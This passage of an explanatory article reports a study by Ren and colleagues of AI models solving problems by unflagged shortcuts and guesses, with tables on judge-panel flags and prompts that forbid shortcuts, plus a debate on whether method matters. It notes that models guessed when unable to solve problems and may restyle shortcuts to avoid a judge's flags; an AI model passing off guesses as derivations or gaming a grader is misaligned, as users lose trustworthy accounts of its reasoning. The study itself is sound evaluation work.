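| Right, not flagged | 33.1% | 26.0% |
| Right, flagged | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| Wrong, flagged | 12.0% | 30.2% |
| Wrong, not flagged | 46.0% | 35.8% |

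Nearly all of the increase in flags comes from wrong answers. Opus 4.8 seems to have guessed more often when it could not solve a problem, and most of those guesses were wrong. Among right answers, the flagged share rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Part of that rise may come from the voting rule, because Opus 4.7 was on the panel and Opus 4.8 was not. Opus 4.8 was worse at these questions, but it is not clear that its right answers had weaker support.

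### When shortcuts are forbidden

If a model uses a shortcut only because it is convenient, it should be able to derive the answer when told to. Ren and colleagues tested this by adding instructions to the prompt for the three models on their panel. One version listed the forbidden shortcuts, and another allowed a search if it was complete and suited the problem. The strictest version required the model to name its method in advance and mark each key step as derived or guessed. Every version let the model reply that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

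| Prompt | Right answers | Right and not flagged | All solutions flagged | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| Complete searches allowed | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Method named in advance | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% |

The instructions cut the number of flagged solutions by 43% to 69%, but the share of answers that were right and unflagged hardly rose. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models mostly could not derive the answers they had reached by shortcut. The results with the milder instructions fit that conclusion well. The strictest instructions also eliminated some good solutions, mostly from Claude Opus 4.7, whose share of right, unflagged answers fell from 41.2% to 33.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share barely fell.

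On contest mathematics, by contrast, prompting the models to prove that their answer was the only possible one raised the share of correct, unflagged answers from 51.9% to 56.2%. The models had sometimes taken shortcuts on these problems even though they could do better. Some of the improvement may be in presentation, because the researchers based the prompts and the judges on the same expert labels, and a model told what the judge flags may just write up its shortcuts differently.

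### A reliable shortcut as a skill

Someone who wants the answer may not care whether the model used the expected method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argues in the Quanta Magazine essay that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to explain their successes away. The example of the six primes supports his view, because the search is quick and works for any number of that kind, and a mathematician with a computer might well do the same.

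Ren and colleagues' data give this reply some further support. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in about 43% of the solutions the panel flagged and 42% of the rest, so on these questions its shortcuts worked about as often as its derivations. GPT-4.1 was right in only 7% of its flagged solutions. Knowing which guess to try is an ability, and Claude Opus 4.7 had much more of it. But a method that fails more than half the time is unreliable, and a reader can't tell from the success rate whether a particular solution is right.

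Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers behind the ConceptARC study, accepts part of the argument. In the same essay, she points to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein shapes, which works even though it relies on statistical associations that nobody understands. She says that whether the method matters depends on the use. She wants right answers for the right reasons "so you can trust these things", including in fields where nobody can easily verify the result.

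The examples differ in how far a reader can rely on the answer alone. Anyone can multiply the six primes to confirm the answer, so it doesn't matter how the model found them. Checking the thallium salt takes a little more work, because the reader has to calculate the figures for the other salits that the model skipped. Claude's rule for the middle colour gives the right answer until someone changes the colours, and a person who saw only the finished grid could not tell that the rule would then fail.
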